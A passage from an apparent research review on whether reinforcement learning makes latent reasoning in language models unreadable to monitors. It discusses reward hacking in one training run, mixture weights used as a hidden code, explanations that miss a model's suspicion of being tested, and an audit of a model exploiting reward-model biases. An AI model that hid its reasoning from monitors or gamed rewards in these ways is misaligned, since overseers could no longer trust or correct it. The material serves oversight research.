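| Before reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 66.7% | 81% |
| Step 200 | 78.0% | 74.6% | 67% |
| Step 600 | 75.0% | 66.1% | 62% |
| Step 800 | 72.6% | 67.8% | 58% |

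By step 800, the checkpoint used for the paper's analysis, accuracy on problems with thoughts had risen by only 1.1 points. The appendix lists 79.3 percent as the overall accuracy of a different, stronger run. The headline comparison therefore seems to be between one run's accuracy on problems with thoughts and another run's accuracy on all problems. Reinforcement learning did improve Switch, most clearly at step 200, but it isn't clear from these figures that better thoughts were the reason.

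The run continued to step 1,964. After about step 1,200, the model began using thoughts on every problem, and the number of blocks per problem rose from about one to about 13 while the average reward gradually fell. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking and stop at step 800 to avoid it. These late checkpoints would have been a harder test for drift, but the paper reports no readings of their thoughts.

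### What the thoughts in Switch contain

The logit lens ranks the exit marker first at every thought. Less probable words can still be informative, and at the first thought of a trigonometry problem they included "inverse", "arc" and "angle". But on problems that the model goes on to solve, the exit marker has an average probability of 0.9998 at the first thought, so the other tokens in a vocabulary of about 150,000 share the remaining 0.0002. Yang and colleagues call the reading qualitative and warn against treating it as a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning. They give no baseline for how often words related to the question would appear by chance.

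The exit marker may have a simple explanation in the curriculum. Blocks had two thoughts in the first stage, four in the next, and so on, and the last thought in each block had to predict the exit marker. The second and fourth thoughts were each last at some stage, so training explicitly taught the model to predict the marker at those positions. Similar readings can appear without these markers. In *LaTER* (2026), latent states from reasoning models such as Qwen3-14B often decoded first to empty strings or line breaks and later to the models' own end markers. An exit marker at the top of the lens is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning has made the thoughts less like language.

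Yang and colleagues had checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but they don't compare the two in the lens readings they report. They do compare signs that the model is about to open a block. At places where the training data would have an entry marker, the probability the model gave to that marker fell from 0.85 to 0.48 after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a linear probe predicting whether the entry marker comes next fell from 91.9 to 88.4 percent on the last layer and stayed at about 75 percent eight layers from the end. These measurements were taken at written positions just before a block, so they don't show what happened to the thoughts inside it.

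To test whether the thoughts matter, the researchers overwrote the vector that the model feeds back at every thought position. They report the effect on problems where the model had used thoughts and answered correctly, so the unmodified model scores 100 percent by construction:

| Change to the thoughts | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each with zeros | 33.3% | 66.7 points |
| Skip the block | 81.0% | 19.0 points |
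| Replace each with a random vector of the same length | 90.5% | 9.5 points |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts perform "problem-specific, causally important computation". The results with random vectors are hard to reconcile with "problem-specific", because those vectors contain nothing about the problem, yet nine in ten answers survive the replacement. Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that a random vector of the same length preserves "local geometry". But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the one it replaces, so it preserves little besides the length. A more mundane explanation for the damage from zeros is that the model has never had to process a vector of length zero, which is the kind of problem with ablation that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about.

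The subset may also be very small. Yang and colleagues don't give its size, but the three accuracies match 7, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21. If it has 21 problems, skipping the block led to two more wrong answers than using random vectors did.

Testing only problems the model had solved also inflates the losses. Almost any disturbance makes a model fail some problems and solve others that it used to fail, but only the failures can show up in this subset. On problems not selected this way, the model scored 72 percent with random vectors and 70 percent when it skipped the block. The same checkpoint normally scores 72.6 percent on MATH-500.

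The thoughts probably carry little information, since they replace so little of the reasoning. On problems that Switch solved with their help, it used about seven thoughts and wrote about 1,200 tokens of text. Each block averaged almost exactly four thoughts, the enforced minimum.

Inserting thoughts from a different problem would better test for problem-specific content. A model might ignore noise and rely on the text, but still be misled by a well-formed thought about the wrong numbers. Cywinski and colleagues found this kind of dependence in CODI when they inserted averages of thoughts that represented a different intermediate result. Until someone does the same with Switch, the evidence shows that it needs a vector of roughly normal length at these positions, and perhaps a little more.

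### The same interventions before and after

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, applied the same interventions to one model before and after reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint comes from a single training run. The main test set has 100 chess positions, so each percentage below has a standard error of about 5 points.

Kshirsagar first trained the base model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate 12,002 examples, each with a position, a good move and a written explanation in five sections, from king safety to possible improvements. A latent curriculum then began replacing the sections in order, each with two continuous thoughts. The share of legal moves was 46 percent with one section replaced, 48 percent with two and 19 percent with three. A stopping rule fixed in advance ended the curriculum there. Reinforcement learning started from the checkpoint with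 two sections replaced, which has four thoughts and still writes the other three sections before its move.

An illegal move, an unreadable output or a false claim of checkmate earns −1. Any other legal move earns up to 1, depending on how close it is to the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. As in Switch, the gradient reaches only the written words. For comparison, Kshirsagar also applied reinforcement learning to a model that writes all five sections.

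| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 38% | 28 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 52% | 0 |
| Four thoughts, before reinforcement learning | 48% | 19 |
| Four thoughts, after reinforcement learning | 61% | 0 |

Reinforcement learning added 14 points to the model that reasons in writing and 13 to the model with continuous thoughts. The two runs differed in length and learning rate, but the gains were similar, so there is no reason to credit the continuous thoughts. All four models matched Stockfish's first choice in only 9 or 10 percent of positions, so they did not become stronger players in the usual sense.

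Kshirsagar then replaced the four thoughts in five ways. The fixed vector is an average of thoughts from 30 other boards, repeated in all four positions. The last column comes from a larger test of only the later model.

| What the model receives as thoughts | Legal moves before | Legal moves after | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One fixed vector | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
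| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| The embedding of a padding token | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The later model's score changed from 61 to 58 percent because of small numerical variations between evaluations. The true gain from reinforcement learning could be smaller than 13 points, since the later model scored 56.7 percent on the larger test and nobody has tested the earlier model on the same positions.

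Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector did not change the share of legal moves before or after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore neither taught this model to use the content of its thoughts nor ended an earlier reliance on it. The thoughts do have some effect, because replacing them with random vectors changed the chosen move on 18 percent of boards before reinforcement learning and 9 percent after, but any small disturbance could have the same effect. Kshirsagar also writes that another board's thoughts would work just as well, which is plausible but was not tested.

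Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to losing its thoughts. When zeros replaced the thoughts, the model kept 2 percent of its usual legal moves before reinforcement learning and 16 percent after it (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: 5 to 23 points). In absolute terms there is no such advantage, because the model lost 47 legal moves before reinforcement learning and 49 after it.

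The test with 1,000 positions suggests that zeros mostly damage the output's format. Only 19.0 percent of outputs contained a move that a program could read, but 59 percent of those moves were legal (11.3 percent of all outputs), about as often as usual. With the padding token, 55 percent of readable moves were legal. The readable outputs may come from easier positions. Still, reinforcement learning may have improved the model's ability to keep to its output format more than its ability to find a legal move without thoughts.

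In both studies, performance collapsed when zeros replaced the thoughts, fell when the thoughts were removed, and fell least when random vectors replaced them. Yang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the thoughts are important to performance, while Kshirsagar takes it as evidence that their content doesn't matter. Kshirsagar doesn't explain why random vectors lowered Switch's score by 9.5 points but barely affected the chess model.

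Selection probably accounts for part of the difference, and the two sets of data agree better than the conclusions drawn from them. In the larger chess test, the model normally made a legal move in 567 positions, and random vectors led to an illegal one in 33 of these. They also turned 21 illegal moves into legal ones. Counting only positions where the move was normally legal, as in Switch's subset, the loss is $33/567$, or 5.8 percent. Over all positions, the net loss is 1.2 points.

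### The closest thing to a measurement of drift

Kshirsagar also tried to read the chess model's thoughts with the Jacobian lens, a recent method. Like the tuned lens, it converts a middle layer's hidden state into the last layer's coordinates before applying the output matrix. It estimates the conversion from how small changes in the middle layer affect the last one. On written chess reasoning, the Jacobian lens at layer 28 identified the piece the text was about to name in about 94 percent of cases, while the logit lens almost never did. On the thoughts, it produced mostly incoherent words that were much the same for every board.

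Kshirsagar fitted this lens only to the model after reinforcement learning, so there are no readings from before it for comparison. The lens worked when checked on written text, but that check cannot show whether the continuous thoughts contain little information or store it in coordinates the lens does not read.

A second measurement covers both stages. For each of the four thoughts, Kshirsagar computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of 100 boards and averaged the results. The overall average was 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning, and the averages for the individual thoughts also agreed to three decimal places. The four thoughts differ from one another, but each is nearly the same across boards. Kshirsagar concludes that the curriculum had already produced a fixed pattern and that reinforcement learning did not change it.

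This comes closer to a before-and-after measurement of the thoughts than anything in the other three studies, but it doesn't measure language anchoring. Like the CKA scores that Chang and colleagues used, it would stay the same if reinforcement learning had rotated every thought by the same matrix. Comparing each board's thought before and after training would detect such a rotation.

Even at a similarity of 0.992, the thoughts could also contain information about the board. The vectors $(100, 6)$ and $(100, -6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.993, yet they can be distinguished by the sign of the second coordinate. A linear probe could test whether the thoughts contain such differences, though the interventions suggest that the model would make little use of them.

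The chess model is therefore a poor test for drift. Its thoughts formed the same near-constant pattern before reinforcement learning, so they were probably just as incoherent then, with no readable content for training to remove. The run was also short, at 150 steps, and used a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ after a higher rate had undone what the model had learned from the curriculum. Kshirsagar found that the resulting change to each weight matrix was concentrated in an average of two or three directions out of a possible 32. Such a narrow update could have shifted the thoughts somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have completely changed how they encode information.

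### Giving the reward a path into the thoughts

In another run from the same starting checkpoint, Kshirsagar let the reward influence the thoughts directly, using a method adapted from SofT-GRPO. At each thought position, the model takes its 20 most probable words, adds random noise to their scores, and feeds back the embedding of the word with the highest resulting score. Because this selection has no useful gradient, the update treats it as if it had been a weighted average of the candidates, an approximation known to be biased.

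Legal moves rose from 44 to 50 percent over 150 steps, and false checkmates fell from 26 to 15. In the model that kept its ordinary thoughts, legal moves had risen from 48 to 61 percent over the same number of steps. Kshirsagar acknowledges that this could mean that better thoughts don't help in this task or that the approximate gradient is hard to learn from. The model whose thoughts were changed also had to adapt to a new kind of input, since the curriculum had prepared it for hidden states.

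Every thought in this run is the embedding of an actual token, but the paper doesn't report which tokens were chosen. Listing them at each checkpoint would have shown, without a lens, whether the reward made the thoughts more or less like chess reasoning.

Jung's Dropout-GRPO uses the reward to train ordinary hidden-state thoughts by passing the gradient back through the recurrence. The model is a Coconut version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with six thoughts and no written steps, so its thoughts have to carry more of the reasoning than those in Switch or the chess model. Besides the small improvement on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 41.67 to 44.00 percent on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and from 61.67 to 64.67 percent on MultiArith. Jung averaged these results over three random seeds, but the starting model comes from a single run.

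On SVAMP, reinforcement learning made up for the accuracy lost during the latent curriculum, relative to the original Qwen model's 43.00 percent. On the other two sets, it recovered only a fraction of the loss. The original model solves 62.47 percent of GSM8K without any examples, compared with 27.29 percent after the curriculum and 29.01 percent after reinforcement learning. Some of the GSM8K gain may also reflect familiarity with the test questions, because one of the training sets, GSM8K-hard, consists of those questions with larger numbers.

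Jung did not decode the thoughts, although this run has more of the conditions for drift than the other three. It lasted 3,000 steps, and the reference model for the KL penalty was replaced every 500 steps, so nothing kept the thoughts close to their starting point for long. For comparison, ordinary GRPO from the same checkpoint left accuracy unchanged, because identical attempts provided no learning signal. A third version kept the dropout but made only one attempt per problem, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 25.09 percent. If the thoughts became less readable through a fixed lens in both versions with dropout, the cause could be the training noise or the updates in general. A decline only in the version that improved would be better evidence that the model had benefited from moving away from language.

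### Fewer thoughts to read

Reinforcement learning can also leave a monitor fewer thoughts to read without changing how the thoughts are encoded. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B with CODI's method and added a small classifier that decides after each thought whether to continue. They then used GRPO to shorten the reasoning. Shorter attempts earn slightly more reward if all attempts at a problem are correct. If some fail, the problem is assumed to be hard, and longer correct attempts earn more.

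The bonus for short reasoning has a coefficient of only 0.0001, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It can still have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. When every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies even a tiny difference.

The average number of thoughts fell from 6 to 1.76, while accuracy rose from 49.73 to 50.11 percent, a difference of about five problems. In a second model, whose number of thoughts already varied with the problem, the average fell from 8.28 to 1.91 and accuracy dropped by 3.26 points. Ning and colleagues did not examine what the remaining thoughts contained.

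The six-thought model may have dropped unnecessary thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model on Llama reached its final answer after 38 percent of its thoughts on average, a little over two of six. But in CODI models that always use six thoughts, the intermediate results tend to appear at thoughts 2 and 4, and the shortened model usually stops before it gets that far. It may now compute those results earlier, perhaps at the start marker, where the 24 in Walt's problem already appeared in Shen and colleagues' model. Or it may have stopped computing them as separate steps. Applying a logit lens to the remaining positions could distinguish these possibilities. If the separate steps are gone, a monitor can follow less of the reasoning, even if each remaining thought is readable.

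## Reinforcement learning on thoughts built from word embeddings

A thought made by mixing word embeddings can be read as a list of words and weights. If rewarding correct answers pulls such thoughts away from language, the change should be visible in these lists. Several groups have trained models that use these mixtures with reinforcement learning. In one study, the models reasoned at least as well when they went back to picking single words as when they used mixtures. But none of the groups measured how readable the lists were before and after training, and building thoughts from word embeddings keeps them close to words by design.

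### What a mixture can hide

The weights in a vocabulary mixture $c = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$ are probabilities, so they can't be negative and they add up to one, which confines $c$ to the convex hull of the embeddings. Arbitrary weights would only confine $c$ to their span, which is probably the whole space, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of embeddings and the space has at most a few thousand dimensions.

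Suppose the toy vocabulary has "30" at $(1, 0)$, "40" at $(0, 1)$, "plus" at $(1, 1)$ and "minus" at $(0, 0)$. The hull is the square with these four corners. The thought $(-0.1, 0.9)$ from the rotation argument lies outside it, so no mixture can equal it.

Even inside the square, the words can be misleading. Equal parts of "30" and "40" give $(0.5, 0.5)$, and so do equal parts of "plus" and "minus". *SofT-GRPO* points out that real models have more tokens than dimensions, so infinitely many mixtures can produce the same vector. At the next step, the bottom layer receives only that vector, not the mixture weights used to make it.

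The model could also use the weights as a code. The mixtures $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ both have "30" as the top word, but a model could learn to add after one and subtract after the other. It could even use "40" wherever it means 30. These thoughts would all still lie within the hull. Pretraining discourages this, because the model learned there to process "40" as 40.

### Giving a mixture a probability

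A mixture is as deterministic as a hidden state, so reinforcement learning needs a source of randomness. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, add Gaussian noise to each mixture before feeding it back. The noisy thought $\tilde{c}$ then has the log-probability

$$\log \pi(\tilde{c}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde{c} - c \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

If the mixture is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the noise turns it into $(1.1, 0.2)$, a correct answer moves future mixtures towards $(1.1, 0.2)$ and a wrong answer moves them away. Wang and colleagues used a formula of the same form for Monet, but this method always adds noise, so it has a learning signal from the first update.

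The noise is about a third of the size of a typical embedding, and it can push a thought out of the hull, as $(1.1, 0.2)$ shows. *SofT-GRPO* objects that a noisy thought almost never equals any mixture of a few words, so the update can't tell which word's probability deserves the credit. Its own method adds noise to the words' scores instead:

$$g_i = \log p_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,g_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,g_j/\tau}}.$$

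The weights $w_i$ replace $p_i$ in the mixture. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a draw from the Gumbel distribution, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. Token $i$ then gets the highest score with probability $p_i$, so always taking the top token would be the same as ordinary sampling. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far a thought departs from a single token.

Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "40" a probability of 0.3, and the draws are 0.2 and 0.9. The scores are $-0.16$ and $-0.30$. The weights are 0.54 and 0.46 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.81 and 0.19 at $\tau = 0.1$, the setting in *SofT-GRPO*. Most draws at $\tau = 0.1$ give more lopsided weights than these. When two tokens are equally likely, one of them gets more than 90 percent of the weight in about 89 percent of draws at that setting. Many of these thoughts are therefore close to single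 words.

For the update, the method stores the scores and computes how probable they would be under the new model:

$$\log \pi_\theta(g) = \sum_i \left[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\right].$$

The ratio between the new and old probabilities then takes the place of GRPO's ratio for a written token.

### Training on mixtures, then decoding in words

Butt and colleagues trained three models with 3 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward depended on the final answer, with partial credit for a wrong answer in the right format. They used no reference reasoning, but the models were instruction-tuned and could already write out their reasoning. Each attempt had up to 512 thoughts, compared with six in Coconut. Attempts this long are practical because the noisy thoughts are stored, which lets training process a whole attempt in one pass, as it does with text.

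In "soft" training, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the mixture, so probabilities of 70 and 30 percent become weights of 84 and 16 percent. A "fuzzy" variant uses a temperature so low that each thought is nearly a single word plus noise. The table compares soft training with ordinary reinforcement learning on words. The first number in each cell is pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt when it always picks the most probable word. The second is pass@32, the percentage it solves at least once in 32 random attempts. Every model reasons in words during these tests.

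| Model and test set | Before training | Trained on words | Trained on soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama 3B, MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 82.6 / 98.5 | 81.2 / 95.1 | 82.6 / 98.3 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH-500 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

Soft training trails training on words by more than four points on pass@1 in both MATH-500 rows, so Butt and colleagues are generous in describing the two as equal on that measure. Soft training does better on pass@32, though for the Llama models this is mainly because training on words reduced the score.

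The result most relevant to anchoring is Butt and colleagues' finding that decoding in words at test time generally worked best, even for models trained on soft tokens. After soft training on GSM8K, Llama 3B solved 77.2 percent of the test problems when it reasoned in words and 74.5 percent when it reasoned in noise-free mixtures. If the model had learned to store essential information in the mixture weights, picking one word at each step should have destroyed that information and lowered accuracy.

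In a rough comparison from the same tables, Llama 3B scored 3.0 points higher on GSM8K with words than with mixtures before soft training and 2.7 points higher after it. The advantage of words fell from 1.4 to 1.0 points for Llama 8B on GSM8K and rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points for Llama 3B on MATH-500. These changes are within the variation between training runs. Thousands of updates on mixtures did not make the models noticeably better at using mixtures than at using words.

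This is good but indirect evidence that soft training left the link between reasoning and words intact. A model that decodes in words writes a new chain of reasoning, which may differ from what its soft thoughts would have contained. The models may also have treated soft thoughts much like words from the start. Butt and colleagues cite *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, which found that models given mixtures tend to rely on the most probable word.

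To decide when a model has finished thinking, they take the top word at each soft thought and stop when this "shadow" text ends with "The final answer is:". Comparing shadow texts from early and late in training would have shown directly whether the thoughts still spelled out a solution, but they used the text only as a stopping rule. A model whose shadow text never reached the phrase would still have had to answer at the length limit.

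Soft training also changed some of the models' other predictions less than training on words did. On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama 3B's average loss on the correct answer rose from 2.86 before training to 3.19 after training on words from MATH, but only to 2.92 after soft training. This smaller rise makes widespread side effects on the thoughts less likely, at least for Llama. Qwen's loss rose almost as much with soft tokens (from 4.67 to 5.49) as with words (to 5.62).

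### A gate between words and mixtures

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the written word and add a mixture to it. Their method, HRPO, samples a word at each step and combines its embedding $\hat{e}$ with a second vector $m$:

$$\text{next input} = a \odot \hat{e} + \sqrt{1 - a^2} \odot (i \odot m).$$

The gates $a$ and $i$ have a separate value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training begins with $a$ close to 1, so the input is almost an ordinary word. The mixture can still matter early on, because at $a = 0.98$ its coefficient is already 0.2, before $i$ reduces it. The model samples a word at every step, so HRPO can use the ordinary probabilities of those words and needs no added noise.

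$m$ is a vocabulary mixture with its length adjusted, although Yue and colleagues describe it as a projection of the hidden state. They also tried feeding back the raw hidden state of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained with a latent curriculum. The model produced nonsense and earned no reward, so reinforcement learning could not improve it. With the mixture alone, the reward rose for a few hundred steps, then collapsed and recovered slowly. The gated version trained stably and beat ordinary GRPO by about one percentage point on average across five science and mathematics benchmarks.

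The paper claims that HRPO produces "readable trajectories" without any supervision of the reasoning. It supports this with a handful of examples and doesn't report how many outputs are readable. The examples show only the sampled words, which are the part of the input that was already text. Yue and colleagues could also have listed the words and weights in $m$.

The examples vary a good deal. For the sum of the proper divisors of 198, the model starts in English, continues mostly in Chinese and correctly arrives at 270. While simplifying $(7^{-1})^{-1}$, it drifts into a passage about teaching music, yet Yue and colleagues list the answer as correct. In another example, it compares in fluent English when two film directors died. It picks the right film but gets both dates wrong, giving 2012 for Miloš Forman, who died in 2018, and 1973 for Lino Brocka, who died in 1991.

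Yue and colleagues say that mixed languages and odd tokens are more common in HRPO than in standard reasoning models. They give no frequencies for HRPO or for the GRPO model they trained for comparison, so the cause could be the mixture or the reward. Mixed English and Chinese is a mild problem for a monitor, which can translate it. The music passage is more worrying because its words seem unrelated to the calculation.

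The mixture, which is the unread part of the input, gained influence during training as its coefficient, $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$, rose steadily. With the setting that gave the mixture the largest initial share, the written reasoning became much shorter. Yue and colleagues suggest that the mixtures capture context that the model would otherwise have to write out. If so, the text remains legible but covers less of the reasoning, and a monitor would need to read the mixtures too.

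### Why training on mixtures collapses

*SofT-GRPO* reports small gains over ordinary GRPO on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, averaging 0.13 points on pass@1 and 2.19 on pass@32. These gains depend on keeping the mixtures narrow. Raising the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, or no longer filtering out the least probable candidates, made training collapse and sharply increased the KL divergence from the original model.

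The paper attributes this to thoughts outside the space of the pretrained embeddings. That can't be literally true, because a weighted average of embeddings always lies within their convex hull. The paper also warns that models can't interpret every point in the hull equally well, which is a better explanation.

After training, the researchers visualized a reasoning path and report that the most probable words remained interpretable. They also noticed new mixtures with high weights on both "Yeah" and "No", which they interpret as the model keeping two branches open. These mixtures could equally reflect uncertainty about one branch. This example is the closest these studies come to observing a change in what mixtures contain, but the researchers don't report how often such mixtures appeared before and after training.

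*Latent-GRPO* (2026) treats collapse as its main problem. It starts from models that had learned latent reasoning through supervised training on written solutions, with each thought a mixture of ten tokens, and argues that reinforcement learning alone can't reliably create this ability. Butt and colleagues skipped this supervised training, but their models could use roughly one thought for each token of written reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model in *Latent-GRPO* uses about 20 thoughts where its written counterpart uses 63 tokens, so each thought has to replace about three tokens.

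*Latent-GRPO* uses the term "latent manifold" for the set of thoughts from which a model can continue sensibly. Random exploration can take a model off this manifold, after which it often rambles without finishing. The method counts an attempt as off-manifold if it reaches the length limit, without examining the thoughts themselves.

The first remedy leaves these attempts out. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, two are wrong and one never ends. Excluding the endless attempt lowers the correct one's advantage from 1.73 to 1.41 and each wrong one's from $-0.58$ to $-0.71$. The endless attempt gets an advantage of zero, so it has no direct influence on the update.

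Another remedy changes the Gumbel noise. In *SofT-GRPO*, the update to a token's log-probability is proportional to

$$A\left(1 - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the attempt's advantage. At the first update, $g_i - \log p_i$ is just the noise. Suppose "30" has a probability of 0.95 and draws noise of $-0.5$. It may still dominate the mixture and lead to the right answer, but the factor in brackets is $1 - e^{0.5} = -0.65$, so the reward pushes "30" down. Averaged over all possible draws, this factor is zero, so the problem is better described as extra randomness than as a constant push in the wrong direction. With only a few attempts per problem, though, it can do real damage.

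*Latent-GRPO* limits each draw to between $-1.5$ and 3.0 and then adds a constant that makes every draw positive. The constant doesn't change the mixture, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, but it makes the update favour all ten tokens after a correct answer and disfavour them after a wrong one. If later updates overshoot the stored score, the method reverses the gradient's sign to preserve this direction. The paper acknowledges that the result is no longer the gradient of an exact probability, but without this remedy training collapsed on both easy and hard problems.

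The last remedy addresses the averaging of different correct attempts, which does the most harm at the first thought, where all attempts still share the same context. Only the correct attempt with the highest average log-probability updates the first thought. All correct attempts still update the later thoughts, because their contexts differ by then.

With these changes, average accuracy on four easier benchmarks rose from 50.5 to 58.3 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On four harder ones, it rose from 27.0 to 41.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO on written reasoning reached 58.0 and 37.5 percent with three to four times as many steps.

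These results are about stability, because the paper tracks accuracy, length and whether attempts finish, but not readability. An equal mixture of "30" and "40" can be easy to read as a list but useless for continuing the reasoning. A model could also finish on time with the right answer while using its word weights as a private code.

### How much of the anchor comes from the design

The study by Butt and colleagues is evidence against the broadest version of the drift claim, that reinforcement learning without reference reasoning inevitably separates continuous thoughts from language. It is much weaker evidence about hidden-state recurrence, because a model that thinks in mixtures of word embeddings applies the logit lens at every step. The output matrix used to produce text also determines the weights of the mixture, which makes up nearly all of the next input. If the hidden states stopped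 lining up with the right rows of that matrix, the model would feed itself the wrong words. With hidden-state recurrence, the model never uses the lens, so the lens's readings can deteriorate without affecting the next thought.

The starting models also help anchor the thoughts to familiar words, because all of them had learned to process and write ordinary reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The collapses suggest that models perform worse when their thoughts move far from those words, which would discourage drift. The collapses also limit what the evidence can show, because the successful runs are largely those that stayed close to familiar words. When Yue and colleagues fed back raw hidden states instead, they got no working model whose thoughts could be compared.

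Drift in a mixture would probably look different from drift in a hidden state. The lists might still contain sensible words while the model came to rely more on the exact weights. One could test for this by replacing each thought with its top word at several points in training. If accuracy fell with single words but rose with full mixtures, the weights would contain information that the words don't.

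The results of Butt and colleagues suggest that their models would pass this test. It is less clear whether the models in *Latent-GRPO* would, because each thought replaces several written words and reinforcement learning changed performance much more. On an enlarged version of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 66.3 percent. *Latent-GRPO* does not report which words made up the thoughts before or after that training.

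## Learned decoders and training constraints that keep thoughts readable

The logit lens works only while thoughts stay close to words, and a reward for correct answers doesn't require them to. To get around this, researchers can train a separate decoder on a finished model's vectors, or train the model so that its thoughts stay readable. Both approaches produce fluent text, but it is much harder to show that the text describes what the model computed, and few of these studies have tested that by changing the thoughts.

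### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the method that Anthropic uses to audit its models. A verbalizer takes in a hidden state $h$ from a middle or late layer, in place of one of its input embeddings, and writes an explanation $z$ of less than 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the explanation and outputs a vector $\hat h(z)$. Both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's reward is

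$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because no gradient can pass through the words it samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by the share of the variance in $h$ that it explains. Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. They first trained both networks on written summaries of the text preceding each hidden state, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

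In early experiments without the summaries, reinforcement learning made some verbalizers' text garbled even as their reconstructions improved, because the training didn't reward readability. The summaries and a KL penalty kept later runs in English, though the writing still got steadily worse. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the later verbalizers don't seem to encode hidden information in their wording.

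The method has helped in real audits. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the explanations long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

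Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had learned about these biases from synthetic documents describing a fictitious study. An AI agent had to discover that the audited model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do so without seeing any of the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, where a simple search soon turned up the fictitious study. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

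The verbalizer could have mentioned reward-model biases without finding them in the hidden state, because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and had learned from the same documents. Autoencoders for a later layer did not bring up reward models, which suggests that the hidden state does influence the output. The source may not matter much to an auditor, since the target has the knowledge either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a particular vector contains.

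### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

Suppose hidden states vary along two coordinates. One is 10 or −10 depending on the topic, and the other is 1 when the model is about to add and −1 when it is about to subtract. If all four combinations are equally common, the total variance is $100 + 1 = 101$. If a verbalizer names the topic correctly but picks the operation at random, the reconstructor can learn to ignore the operation and still explain $100/101$, or 99 percent, of the variance. If a verbalizer also names the topic correctly but always swaps "adding" and "subtracting", the reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap and explain 100 percent.

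The reversal is the rotation argument applied to words instead of coordinates. Starting from ordinary summaries makes it unlikely, but errors in details are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. They advise reading for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several positions. That advice is awkward for monitoring arithmetic, where an explanation may get an important detail wrong, such as whether a number is 30 or 40.

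An explanation can also miss something important. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The explanations revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own text did, even at tokens right next to the written remark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. In one test, the explanation was that Claude, while writing a couplet, planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. This worked about half the time. In a second test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The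 second test is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the intended output.

Both results show that the reconstructor's directions have predictable effects. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was correct, because adding a "mouse" direction could make the model mention a mouse even if it had never planned to mention a rabbit.

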